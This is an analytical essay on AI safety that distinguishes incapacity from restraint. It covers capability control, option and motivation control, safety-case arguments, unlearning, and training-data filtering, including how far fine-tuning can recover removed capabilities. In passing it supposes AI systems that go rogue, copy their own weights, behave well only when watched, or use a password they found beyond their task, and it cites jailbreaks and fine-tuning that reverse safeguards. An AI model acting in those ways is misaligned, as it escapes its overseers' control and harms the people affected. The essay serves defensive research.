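# Restraint and incapacity as AI safety properties, and how each is verified

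## Two ways for an AI system to be harmless

An AI system may be harmless through incapacity or restraint. Incapacity means that the system cannot cause a specified harm, given specified tools, access and effort. Restraint means that it can cause that harm but reliably does not. Developers rely on both, often within one product, and need different evidence for each.

Suppose a user asks two chatbots for instructions to make a dangerous virus spread more easily between people. The developer of one chatbot kept virology papers out of its training data, so it cannot give a useful answer. The other chatbot learned from those papers and could answer competently, but it declines. Both may say, in nearly the same words, that they are unable to help, because a developer can train a chatbot to refuse even requests it could not fulfill.

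The two chatbots could later fail in different ways. The chatbot without virology becomes dangerous if someone trains it on the missing papers or connects it to a search engine that finds them. Its developer may also have misjudged how much virology it learned from other material. The chatbot that declines already has the knowledge, and only its disposition to decline keeps that knowledge from the user. Attackers often defeat such dispositions. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with contributions from over 100 experts, mentions one project that collected more than 60,000 successful attempts to make leading models violate their developers' policies.

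Unlike a chatbot that lacks dangerous knowledge, one that has it but declines harmful requests can still help a vaccine researcher, whose questions overlap with those of someone building a weapon. This knowledge is dual-use, meaning it has both beneficial and harmful uses, so a developer who removes it also takes it away from legitimate users.

### Weights, training and safeguards

How long either chatbot stays harmless depends a good deal on where its safeguard is, and describing that location requires a few terms from machine learning.

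A model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, that set the strength of the connections in a neural network. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them step by step as the model makes mistakes on examples. In pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, the model acquires most of its general knowledge from billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or sound. According to Bengio and colleagues, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Fine-tuning trains the pretrained model further on a smaller set of data and costs far less.

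Refusal training is fine-tuning that rewards a model for turning down harmful requests. Developers usually do this with example answers and ratings from human reviewers. A safety classifier is a separate automated check that flags or blocks dangerous requests and answers. It is part of the product built around the model, not part of the model's weights. (Bengio and colleagues illustrate the difference between model and system with GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with an interface, content processing and web access.) An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer publishes, so anyone can download, run and alter it. Users can reach a closed model only through a service that the developer runs.

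These arrangements fail in different ways. A classifier protects only the systems that run it, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that anyone who holds the weights can trivially disable or bypass it. The effects of refusal training are copied along with the weights, but so is the underlying knowledge. According to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse safeguards that developers train into a model after it has acquired such knowledge.

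Dangerous capabilities are harder to add to a model that never saw the relevant material in training. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers filtered text on biological hazards out of the pretraining data. The resulting model was over ten times more resistant to learning the missing capabilities through fine-tuning than models with defences added after pretraining. This result is relative to other defences, so a determined and well-funded group might still succeed.

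Publishing the weights is also irreversible, since nobody can recall the copies. A thief who obtained a closed model's weights could strip out its safeguards in the same way. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, though they judge that current security may be insufficient against sophisticated attackers. A developer that relies on a closed model's refusals therefore also relies on the security of its servers.

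### From capability control to option control

Well before modern chatbots, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished between AI systems that are unable to cause harm and those that are unwilling to. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) concerns hypothetical machines far more intelligent than people. Bostrom used the term "control problem" for the question of how developers could get such a machine to act as they wish. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, summarises his argument that developers cannot solve this problem by observing the machine's behaviour, which leaves them with two families of methods: capability control, which limits what the machine can do, and motivation selection, which shapes its goals. Capability control is attractive because, as Danaher (2014) explains in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)*, it is supposed to keep people safe from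 the machine "whatever its motivations might be".

Bostrom listed four methods of capability control, and *Superintelligence Safety* (2019) reproduces his definitions:

- Boxing confines the system so that it can affect the outside world only through a restricted, approved channel.
- Incentive methods place the system in an environment that rewards good conduct, for instance among other agents of similar power that can punish it.
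- Stunting limits the system's cognitive abilities or its influence over its own internal processes.
- Tripwires are diagnostic tests, possibly hidden from the system, that trigger a shutdown when they detect dangerous activity.

Capability control includes more than incapacity. Stunting comes closest to incapacity. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) describes it as running the AI on inferior hardware or with inferior data, which makes it an ancestor of today's data filtering. Boxing, more generally called containment, leaves the system's skills intact but denies it the access it would need to use them. Incentive methods may leave the system with both its skills and its access, but give it less reason to misuse them. Tripwires act only after the system has begun to misbehave or has shown a dangerous ability.

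Motivation selection also has four methods. In direct specification, developers program rules or goals into the machine, as in Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. Domesticity gives the machine the aim of acting only on a small scale and within a narrow context. Indirect normativity gives it a procedure for working out its own standards. Augmentation starts with a being that has acceptable motives, such as a human, and raises its intelligence. A domesticated machine might behave identically to a boxed one, but it stays within its limits because it does not try to leave them, whereas the boxed machine cannot leave. Danaher points out that the domesticated machine's understanding of a small and constrained impact would have to match that of its developers.

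*Superintelligence Safety* considered both families from the standpoint of requirements engineering, the discipline of specifying what a system must and must not do. It judged that engineers could express most of capability control as constraints using existing methods, but that motivation selection would be much harder to specify. This was an early sign that capability control might also be easier to verify, although writing down a constraint does not show that a system satisfies it.

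The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has since drawn this distinction differently in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*. He considers an AI that might go rogue, which roughly means seeking power in ways its developers would not accept. On his account, an AI goes rogue when it prefers its best rogue option to its best non-rogue option. That preference depends partly on the options themselves, above all on how likely the rogue attempt is to succeed, and partly on the AI's motivations: how much it wants the power, how much it dislikes the means of getting it and the consequences of failing, and how satisfied it is with the alternative.

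Option control changes the options available to an AI while holding its motivations fixed. Motivation control aims at an AI that rejects rogue options even when they are really available. For example, suppose an AI could copy its own weights to an outside server. Better security at the laboratory is option control because it lowers the chance that an attempt succeeds, while training the AI to be averse to unauthorised copying is motivation control.

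Carlsmith further divides option control into restricting rogue options, which removes paths to successful misconduct or makes them less likely to work, and other incentive shaping, such as making cooperation more rewarding for the AI. An AI's options depend on its capabilities and its environment, so a developer can restrict them by withholding a skill or securing the surroundings. Carlsmith divides ways of securing the surroundings into oversight and static barriers, like a prison's guards and bars. This scheme fits the distinction between restraint and incapacity more neatly than Bostrom's does. Restricting options corresponds to incapacity, either of the system alone or of the system in its setting, and motivation control corresponds to restraint. Incentive shaping is harder to place, since an AI that behaves well because cooperation is rewarded may stop when the rewards do.

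Carlsmith thinks both approaches have limits. Option control cannot restrict a superintelligence so much that it is no longer vastly better than people at all cognitive tasks, because it would then no longer be a superintelligence. A superintelligence might also find strategies that humans could neither anticipate nor recognise, which is why writers on the subject have long doubted boxing. Carlsmith quotes Bostrom's prediction that "sooner or later, it will out." The difficulty with motivation control is what Carlsmith calls "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers cannot safely give an AI a real chance to take over to see whether it declines, so they have to infer what it would do from its behaviour in safe tests. Carlsmith does not regard the inference as hopeless. He is confident that his best friend would not kill him given the chance, though the friend has never had one.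 He expects option control to be most useful for systems short of superintelligence, and thinks a mature science of motivation control will be needed beyond that point.

Bostrom and Carlsmith were mainly concerned with machines that act on their own aims, whereas in the virus example the bad intention belongs to the user. The distinction still applies, but "motivation" may be too strong a word for what makes a chatbot decline a request. Restraint requires only that the system reliably does not cause the harm, whatever inside it produces that behaviour.

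### Four kinds of safety argument

Developers and regulators need a more practical form of the distinction because they must decide whether to release particular systems. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) examines how a developer could justify such a decision. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. Six industries in the United Kingdom already use the method. Clymer and colleagues want AI developers to show that the probability of a catastrophe during the deployment period is below an acceptable threshold, such as 0.1%. They include catastrophes caused by human misuse, by AI systems acting on their own, and by a mixture of the two. They sort the possible arguments into four categories.

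| Argument | What the developer claims | Property it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting | Incapacity of the system itself |
| Control | The system could not cause a catastrophe given the measures around it | Incapacity of the system in its surroundings |
| Trustworthiness | The system could cause a catastrophe but robustly behaves as intended | Restraint |
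| Deference | Credible AI advisers judge the system to be safe | Restraint and competence of the advisers |

An inability argument is the most demanding claim about capability. It has to hold even if someone runs the system on unmonitored servers with substantial computing power, so a sound one would still hold if the weights were stolen or published. Testers support it by trying seriously to elicit the dangerous capability, including by fine-tuning the system. A control argument also claims that the system is unable to cause harm, but takes its surroundings into account. Clymer and colleagues give the example of a system that could develop a weapon of mass destruction with unrestricted internet access but is prevented by monitoring. The argument no longer holds if the monitoring stops, so it offers little assurance about an open-weight model that strangers run on their own machines.

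To make a trustworthiness argument, a developer must show that the system behaved well wherever testers could evaluate it reliably, and that it will continue to behave well throughout its deployment. Clymer and colleagues see two main threats to the second claim. First, the system may be used under different conditions from those in testing. For example, users may collectively put more effort into defeating its refusals than testers did. Second, some inputs that trigger catastrophic misbehaviour may be too rare to appear in testing but still appear in deployment, where the system receives far more inputs.

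Deferring to AI advisers on whether a system is safe shifts the burden to those advisers. They must be at least as good as human decision-makers at judging safety, and they must consistently give their honest best judgement, which is itself a claim that they are trustworthy. Their verdict does not show whether the system is incapable or restrained, since they might call it safe for either reason.

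The categories in the table overlap. Clymer and colleagues place unlearning, which is training a finished model to lose particular knowledge or skills, among their control arguments, although it aims to remove a capability. Conversely, one of their trustworthiness arguments depends on an incapacity. If a system lacks the skills to fake good behaviour while waiting for an opportunity to misbehave, its good behaviour in tests is better evidence of how it will act later. A full safety case would normally combine several arguments, since a deployed product has many parts and each needs its own justification.

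Clymer and colleagues expected developers to rely mostly on inability at first, then on control, then on trustworthiness, and eventually on deference, as systems grew more powerful. Later events fit the start of that sequence. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards after testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Those companies could no longer argue that their models were safe from this misuse because they were incapable of helping with it, though the models may still have been unable to give such help.

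This distinction raises three questions. The first is what exactly each property means, since the chatbot without virology knowledge counts as unable only under some assumption about the tools and further training it might receive. The second is how anyone can check a claim to either property, when testers can try only some of the ways to elicit a capability and can safely create only some of the situations in which restraint would matter. The third is which property is worth more. The answer may well depend on who holds the weights, how much useful work draws on the same knowledge, and how capable the system has become.

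## What counts as being unable and what counts as refraining

A chatbot that lacks knowledge of virology cannot help with a dangerous virus until someone teaches it the subject. Nearly every claim that an AI system "cannot" do something has a similar limit. Nobody can check such a claim unless it specifies the harm, the setting in which the system runs, and the effort people might put into making the system cause that harm.

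### Incapacity up to a stated effort

The setting includes who can reach the system, which tools it can use and which safeguards surround it. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists similar details under "operational context": the access method, configuration, auxiliary tools, query or token budget, and hardware. It adds that evaluators should identify the exact system, including its version and whether it has been fine-tuned.

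Effort, written E, is whatever people spend on bringing out the harmful behaviour. It may be money, data, computing or skill, and it may go into prompts, tools or further training. Let C(E) be the best performance on the harmful task that anyone can get from the system, in the stated setting, by spending at most E. C(E) never falls as E rises, because someone with a larger budget can always leave part of it unspent. Let h be the level of performance at which the harm becomes possible. The system is incapable up to E if

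*C(E) < h*

and its recovery cost, R, is the effort at which this stops being true:

*R = the smallest E for which C(E) ≥ h*

For a model that never had the capability, R is the cost of adding it.

Suppose h is a score of 60% on a test of practical virology, and a model scores 20% when testers just ask it the questions. Careful prompting that costs $1,000 raises the score to 25%, fine-tuning for $10,000 raises it to 45%, and fine-tuning for $200,000 raises it to 70%. If these were the best possible results at each price, the model would be incapable up to $10,000, and its recovery cost, R, would lie between $10,000 and $200,000. In practice, testers never know that they have found the best method. A successful attempt therefore sets an upper limit on R, but a failed attempt shows only that one method did not work at that price.

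R also varies between attackers. A state laboratory that already owns the missing data would spend much less than a group that had to collect it, so a developer should say whose costs its figure describes. Wherever people can alter the weights, R has an upper limit, because at worst they can discard the weights and train a new model that has the capability. No model is incapable at every level of effort, and raising the recovery cost above the cost of a substitute adds no safety.

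Choosing h is hard because most systems succeed only some of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a study of how training improves reasoning, sorts tasks by the probability that a model solves them with a given amount of computation. It sets a threshold near zero, below which success is practically impossible, and a higher one, above which the model succeeds reliably. Many dangerous tasks could fall between the two. If a model writes a working attack program in 1% of attempts, 300 independent attempts have about a 95% chance of producing at least one. An attacker can test each program by running it, so a 1% success rate may be enough. The same rate would be far less useful for a laboratory protocol, where each failed attempt could take weeks.

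For misuse, C(E) has to measure what a person can do with the system. Harding and Sharadin (2024) point out in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* that inexperienced programmers might be able to create malware using a model that could not create it on its own.

One proposal distinguishes failing at a task from not attempting it. It holds that a model can do something if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever it is "trying" to. "Trying" here means that aiming at the task is the best explanation of the model's output, and does not imply that models have intentions. To test for it, an evaluator checks that the output changes when the input changes in ways that matter to the task, and stays the same when the input changes in other ways. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, then asks for the sum of 23 and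 34. The answer is correct, but the model is not adding, since it would presumably still output 57 if the user replaced 23 with 24. The evaluator discards outputs that were not directed at the task and scores the rest.

The distinction between being unable and refraining matters for dangerous capabilities because safety training produces many outputs that are not attempts. Suppose a model refuses 950 of 1,000 virology questions and answers 45 of the other 50 correctly. Its score is 4.5% if refusals count as failures and 90% if they are excluded. The higher figure could mislead too, since the model may have refused the hardest questions. Harding and Sharadin warn against drawing conclusions about an ability when the model attempts only a narrow range of queries.

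C(E) differs from their account in two ways. They ask whether suitable background conditions exist at all, while C(E) includes only those that someone could find within a budget. They also identify a model by its weights and architecture, so a fine-tuned version is a different model. Under C(E), fine-tuning counts as effort spent on the original, because someone who downloads or steals the weights can fine-tune them.

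### Three sources of incapacity

A system may be unable to cause a harm because it lacks knowledge or skill, lacks access or tools, or has limited autonomy or generality. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give example claims of each kind in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. A developer might claim that a system cannot work out information outside an approved body of knowledge, that it cannot connect to external databases or the internet, or that it cannot start tasks without explicit human instruction.

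Supplying missing knowledge takes data and training, and the data may be hard to get. Supplying missing access is often easy for whoever runs the system, who may only have to change a setting, but very hard for everyone else. A developer who reports a single estimate of how hard it would be to reconnect a disconnected system is therefore probably describing the difficulty for outsiders.

Autonomy and generality limit how a system can use its knowledge. A chatbot that answers one question at a time may have enough knowledge for a cyberattack but be unable to plan and carry one out over several days. A program that only predicts the shapes of proteins, however accurately, cannot write a fraudulent email. How long a limit on autonomy lasts depends on its cause. If the chatbot stops after each answer only because its software waits for a user, a short program that feeds its answers back as new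 instructions could remove the limit. If the model loses track of long tasks, removing the limit takes more training or a better model.

Limited autonomy is a weak defence against misuse, because a person who wants to cause harm can keep the task going, carry out the physical steps and ask the next question. It is a stronger defence against harm that a system might cause without such a person.

### Removal, suppression and the reference model

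A low score on a test for a dangerous capability may mean that the model lacks the capability, or that something prevents it from showing. Suppressing a capability, unlike removing it, leaves it in the model. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) makes a related distinction between latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, and absent ones, which a model can acquire only through training.

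Suppression closely resembles what philosophers, following Mark Johnston, call a masked disposition. A disposition is a tendency that something has even when it is not showing it, as an unbroken glass is still fragile. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) illustrates masking with a crystal glass stuffed with styrofoam packaging. The glass would not break if someone struck it, but it is still fragile, and anyone who takes out the packaging can break it. A model that still holds a dangerous answer but never gives it resembles the packed glass. By the definition above, it is incapable only up to the effort needed to extract the answer, which may be no more than writing a clever prompt. Whatever suppresses the answer is harder to see than packaging, because it may consist of changes to the same weights that hold the knowledge.

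A model may already have a capability that it shows only after further training. If testers fine-tune a model on conversations that contain no virology and its virology score jumps, it must already have had the knowledge, because the new data could not have taught it. Fine-tuning on virology textbooks gives a less certain result, because the model might be recovering old knowledge or learning the subject for the first time. To tell which, testers need to know how quickly a model that had never seen the material would learn it.

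*The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) uses a model retrained without the data to be forgotten as the standard for all unlearning. Developers train this reference model from scratch on a training set D, leaving out a precisely specified part of it, the forget set F. Training involves chance, so it could produce many slightly different models. Unlearning is exact if the procedure yields the same distribution of models as retraining would, and approximate if the two distributions lie within a stated distance of each other. Researchers may measure that distance in the models' weights or in their behaviour.

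Yoon and colleagues argue that much of what researchers call unlearning aims at something other than deletion. Some methods lower the probability of particular outputs. Others disturb the model's internal representations so that its answers become confused, overwrite one fact with another, train the model to say that it does not know, or leave the weights alone and filter the output. Common tests cannot distinguish these methods from deletion because they count any failure to reproduce the expected answer as forgetting. A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on such a test, while the reference model might score lower because it could still give a partly correct answer from what it learned elsewhere. Yoon and colleagues also cite findings that a little fine-tuning, or storing the weights at lower precision, can reveal information that a model had supposedly forgotten.

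They would keep the word "unlearning" for deletion in the strict sense. Safety researchers usually mean something broader, and they often cannot name a forget set. Yoon and colleagues give the example of making a model forget how to help with bombs. Somebody has to decide whether that covers only step-by-step instructions or also much of the relevant chemistry, which is a policy choice that a list of documents cannot settle.

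These researchers can still use the reference model to measure removal. If a treated model relearns dangerous virology much faster than the reference model does, some of the old knowledge probably remains. But matching the reference does not make a model safe. Yoon and colleagues note that training data can contribute to general skills, such as mathematical reasoning, that apply well beyond the original examples. They say a model may properly keep such a skill if the retrained reference model has it too. By the same logic, if the remaining data are enough to teach dangerous virology, a perfect deletion leaves a dangerous model. Incapacity depends on whether C(E) stays below h, regardless of how the model was trained.

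### Restraint as a disposition

Restraint is a disposition too, and a claim about it must also state which situations it covers. A system is restrained with respect to a harm if it reliably does not cause that harm across a stated range of situations in which the harm is open to it. A harm is open to a system when the system is capable of causing it and nothing in the setting prevents the system from doing so.

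Situations in which a model has no opportunity to cause a harm should not count as refraining from it. A customer-service chatbot might handle a million conversations about late parcels without taking part in a cyberattack, and none of them would show restraint. An evaluator of restraint has to discard such cases, just as Harding and Sharadin discard outputs that were not attempts when they assess capability.

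"Reliably" may refer to an average or to the worst case. A system that causes a harm in one of every 100,000 opportunities has a low average rate, but it would cause that harm about 100 times in ten million opportunities. The average is also a poor guide when attackers can choose the situation. An unusual wording that always defeats a chatbot's refusals may be very rare in ordinary use, then become common once somebody publishes it. Such a wording shows both that the chatbot has the capability and that its restraint does not extend to that situation.

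Restraint in responding to users' requests differs from restraint in a system's own actions. When a user asks for a weapon design, the harmful aim comes from the user and is usually visible in the request, though it may be disguised. During a long task, a system may do something harmful that nobody asked for. Suppose a company tells an AI agent to speed up a slow database, and the agent finds an administrator's password in an old file. It might use the password because that is the quickest way to finish. A model that refuses every request for help with hacking could still do this, since training on requests need not affect what it does with passwords it finds.

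Tests of how a system responds to requests therefore need to cover a range of subjects, wordings and levels of user persistence, while tests of its own actions need to cover a range of opportunities, obstacles and possible gains from prohibited actions. The relevant capability also differs, because a malicious user may spend months on prompts and fine-tuning, whereas an agent acting without such a user has only its existing skills, the tools within its reach and the time its task allows. A model might be unable to cause a harm by itself even though a determined person could recover the capability with little effort.

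A system that has never had an opportunity to cause the harm in question may still be fully restrained, just as a glass may be fragile although nobody has dropped it. Its clean record is no evidence either way, so evidence of its restraint has to come from its behaviour in other situations or from knowledge of how it works inside. Carlsmith's confidence in his friend rests on such indirect evidence.

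A system that behaves well only while people are watching is restrained when watched and unrestrained otherwise. This is hard to test for because a test is usually a watched situation. The philosopher C. B. Martin described similar cases involving dispositions, now called "finks". In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a crystal glass would turn into steel if someone were about to strike it. The glass is fragile now, but a person who tested it with a hammer would conclude that it was not.

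The parallel is loose because watching a model does not change its weights. The model is still disposed to misbehave when unwatched, but it is watched throughout the test. A service that hands dangerous questions to a weaker model is closer to the glass example, because the question itself causes the model under test to be replaced. If a system behaves well only when it detects that it is being watched, an operator could try to watch everything it does. That may well prevent the harm, but the protection comes from the watching and lasts only as long as the system keeps detecting it.

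### Incapacity that depends on the surroundings

A capable model in a sealed computer, with no network and no one to read its output, cannot attack anything. Whether it counts as "unable" depends on whether the word refers to general or specific abilities, a distinction philosophers draw. A trained tennis player who is miles from a court, without a racket, has the general ability to serve but lacks the specific ability, because she is in no position to do it. In the same way, the sealed model keeps its general ability to attack networks but lacks the specific ability.

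The philosopher Kadri Vihvelin's distinction between narrow and wide abilities fits this case even better. Narrow abilities come from an agent's internal constitution alone, so two exact duplicates have the same ones. Wide abilities also depend on the surroundings. A copied set of weights is about as close to an exact duplicate as any object gets, which means that a thief who copies the sealed model acquires all of its narrow abilities and none of its isolation. In these terms, the inability arguments that Clymer and colleagues describe deny a narrow ability, and their control arguments deny only a wide one. (Strictly, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reserves "ability" for agents. Harding and Sharadin borrow from the philosophy of abilities while leaving open whether any AI model is an agent.)

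A model that knows no virology is incapable on its own unless someone does the work of teaching it the subject. With a search engine, it may be capable with almost no extra work, provided that the information is online and the model can understand and apply it. A developer who filtered virology out of the training data can therefore truthfully claim that the model alone is incapable, but this gives little assurance about a product that includes search.

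*Frankfurt Enablers and Frankfurt Disablers* gives a reason to count the search engine all the time, not only when the model uses it. The paper concerns thought experiments, named after the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in which somebody stands ready to make a person act in a certain way but never has to intervene, because the person acts that way anyway. It introduces an "enabler", an intervener who would make it possible for the agent to perform some action on receiving a signal. The paper concludes that conditions that never come about can still affect what an agent is capable of. It finds no principled reason to count such enablers while ignoring the interveners in the standard cases.

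The same consistency is useful for AI systems. A search engine that runs only when queried is an enabler. An outside safety classifier that acts only to block a dangerous answer has the opposite effect, and an assessment of the product should include both. C(E) is the best that attackers can get past the classifier while it is running, and may exceed h at once if it is removed. Harding and Sharadin similarly treat content filters as background conditions rather than parts of the model. For a commercial product, they would hold fixed whatever the developer controls and vary only what users can change, which is usually the prompt.

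When a classifier blocks an answer, this does not show that the model refrained or that it lacked the capability, because the model may have written the answer in full before the classifier stopped it. The philosopher Randolph Clarke argued that when something outside a person's control would stop them from acting, there is an ordinary sense in which they are unable to act, even if their competence is unimpaired. That describes the model behind the classifier fairly well, but not the operator, who can switch the classifier off, or anyone who runs a copy of the weights elsewhere.

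### Does trained refusal make a system unable?

Writers on safety cases sometimes fail to separate incapacity from restraint. Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and built a taxonomy of the claims, arguments and evidence that a safety case may contain. One category covers systems that are safe because their capabilities are limited, including by "intrinsic" limits, which are internal to the model. In their example of an argument from intrinsic limits, they combine the claim that a system is "not capable of causing serious harm, regardless of how it is modified or used" with the claim that safety training enforces refusal across the scenarios that testers tried.

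The statement about refusal cannot support the claim, which covers every use and every modification. Refusal across tested scenarios is evidence of restraint only over a limited range, and a small amount of fine-tuning, which is one such modification, can reverse refusal training. Lee and colleagues count refusal as intrinsic only when it comes from the model, and they classify outside filters as controls. This distinguishes safeguards by where they are located, but it does not separate a model that lacks a capability from one that has it and declines to use it.

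Their usage has some philosophical support. Keith Lehrer imagined a person with a pathological aversion to red sweets. He would succeed in taking one if he chose to, but he cannot bring himself to choose it. Lehrer concluded that he is unable to touch them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that the ordinary notion of ability seems to include psychological requirements as well as physical ones. On this view, a model with a strong enough trained aversion to helping with weapons might be unable to help.

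The argument fails for safety purposes because the man with the aversion is the only person whose choices matter in Lehrer's example. An AI model has users, operators and possibly thieves, who can reword the request or retrain the aversion away. Measuring the effort needed to remove the aversion takes these people into account. If that effort were as great as the effort of teaching the subject to a model that had never been trained on it, the difference between refusal and ignorance would matter little in practice to an attacker. A developer who wants to call a refusing model incapable therefore has to measure that effort, using testers who are free to fine-tune the model. Otherwise the developer can claim restraint, and has to state the range of situations in which it holds.

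## How dangerous capabilities are removed or never learned

A developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data, confine what a model learns from it to weights that the developer later deletes, or train the finished model to lose what it learned, which is called unlearning. With the first two methods, correcting a mistake in the data may mean repeating months of pretraining. Unlearning takes much less computation to try and to repeat, but by then the dangerous material has affected many of the model's weights, and nobody knows exactly which ones.

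### Filtering the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep a language model from learning "biothreat proxy knowledge", meaning facts about subjects such as virology and reverse genetics that relate to biological weapons but are not hazardous themselves. Pretraining datasets contain at least hundreds of millions of documents, far too many for experts to read, so the researchers used two filters in sequence.

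The first filter searches each document for key terms, such as "pathogen", from a list that a language model compiled from 24,453 scientific documents on these subjects. More than 90% of documents contain fewer than two of the terms and go straight into the training data. The rest go to a small classifier, which O'Brien and colleagues trained on about 198,000 documents, some labeled by experts. It estimates how likely each document is to contain the unwanted knowledge, and the developer drops those that score above a threshold. The classifier used 0.83% as much computing as training the model itself.

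O'Brien and colleagues then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the weights described earlier) on 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One model saw unfiltered data. For another, they removed every document flagged by the term list, without using the classifier. This removed 8.42% of documents from the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% from a shorter final stage with more specialised text. For a third model, they used the classifier in the final stage, which reduced the share removed there to 4.96%. The filtered models trained for slightly more than one pass over the remaining text so that all the models saw the same number of tokens.

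Both filters were deliberately broad and removed much harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) puts the precision of this filtering at 44% when it caught 98% of the target documents, so more than half of what it removed was not target material.

O'Brien and colleagues tested what the models had failed to learn with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of biothreat proxy knowledge. Always choosing the longest of the four answers would score 46%, so they discarded questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version, in which the model rates each answer separately and cannot compare the options. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. They showed no apparent loss on tests of unrelated knowledge, common-sense reasoning and reading comprehension.

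An unlearning method called circuit breaking, applied to the unfiltered model, did about as well in these tests. The two approaches performed differently when O'Brien and colleagues simulated an attack by fine-tuning the models on the 24,453 documents for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. A step is one adjustment of the weights after a small batch of examples. The filtered models substantially resisted the attack throughout. Earlier researchers had consistently undone safeguards added after pretraining within several hundred steps, and often fewer.

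Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text left the filtered models' scores on dangerous biology unchanged, but it quickly undid circuit breaking. The knowledge came back in the circuit-broken models without any relevant new data, which is the sign of suppression described earlier.

Filtering gave no protection when the dangerous information came with the question. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and supplied each question with its abstract. The filtered models answered well because they could still read and apply information they had never memorised. O'Brien and colleagues add that connecting a filtered model to a search engine may not help an attacker much, since the attacker could use the search engine directly.

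O'Brien and colleagues also tried to improve on filtering by teaching the model false biology. They had a language model rewrite the dangerous documents with errors and mixed the results into the final stage of training. This produced no convincing benefit over filtering alone, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that even wrong text about biology helped the models guess the answers.

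Filtering seems better at removing knowledge than at preventing harmful behaviour. When other researchers filtered toxic text out of the training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers after safety training than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs precise facts from a small set of documents to help with a weapon, but needs no special knowledge to be abusive or comply with a harmful request. If they are right, a developer can use filtering to make a model incapable of some harms but should not expect it to produce restraint.

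### Filtering in protein models

A later study of filtering, in models trained on proteins instead of text, appears to support the opposite conclusion. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model learns to fill in missing amino acids much as a text model learns to predict words. Biologists use such models to estimate how a mutation will change a protein. These estimates can help them design medicines, but might also help someone design a dangerous virus. Developers usually publish the models' weights, and filtering has been their preferred safeguard. The developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA, left the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes out of its training data.

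Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained models with the ESM-2 architecture at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. They compared filters ranging from one that removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans to one that removed all viral proteins and their close relatives.

At every model size, the broad filters made the models worse at filling in viral proteins and left their performance on other proteins almost unchanged. The effect grew with model size. From 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the unfiltered models' score for ranking the effects of mutations in viral proteins rose by 0.196, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match with laboratory measurements. The score of models trained without viral proteins rose by only 0.071. On non-viral proteins, both groups improved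 by almost the same amount.

Those averages combine very different results for different viruses. About three quarters of the drop in the largest model's ability to fill in viral proteins came from a single family, the retroviruses, which includes HIV. The unfiltered models were best at retroviruses, so their performance there had the most room to fall. For the influenza family, filtering barely changed the predictions about mutations. A developer who looked only at the average could overestimate the protection against viruses other than retroviruses.

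Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral proteins that the filter had removed, and counted performance as recovered when it matched that of an unfiltered model of the same size. Even the most expensive case, the 3-billion-parameter model, needed only 12 to 20 hours on one H100, a widely used AI chip, which they price at $47 to $79. The recovered models became slightly worse on non-viral proteins, but by far less than they improved on viral ones.

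*Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), the account of the study published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes filtering as "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". AISI staff co-wrote the study, so this account is not independent confirmation. Scale Labs' *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* separately reports that fine-tuning can rapidly recover excluded knowledge in some cases, and that the models' internal representations may already contain dual-use information that a simple statistical probe can extract.

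### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from what filtering is compared with. O'Brien and colleagues compared it with other safeguards and found it more than ten times as resistant. Maiwald and colleagues compared it with what an attacker could afford. They estimate that one of O'Brien and colleagues' fine-tuning runs took about ten hours on a more powerful chip and cost about $50. The attack that the language model resisted therefore cost a similar amount in computing to the attack that restored the protein model. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not very much, and that someone who can manage 100 steps can almost certainly manage more.

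Computing is only part of the recovery cost, and the cost of data differs greatly between the two cases. Most of the relevant protein sequences are in public databases, so Maiwald and colleagues left the cost of finding and preparing them out of their estimate. Text that would teach a language model about biological weapons is harder to assemble. O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, despite containing only harmless proxy knowledge. They expect that good data, more than computing, may be the attacker's main obstacle.

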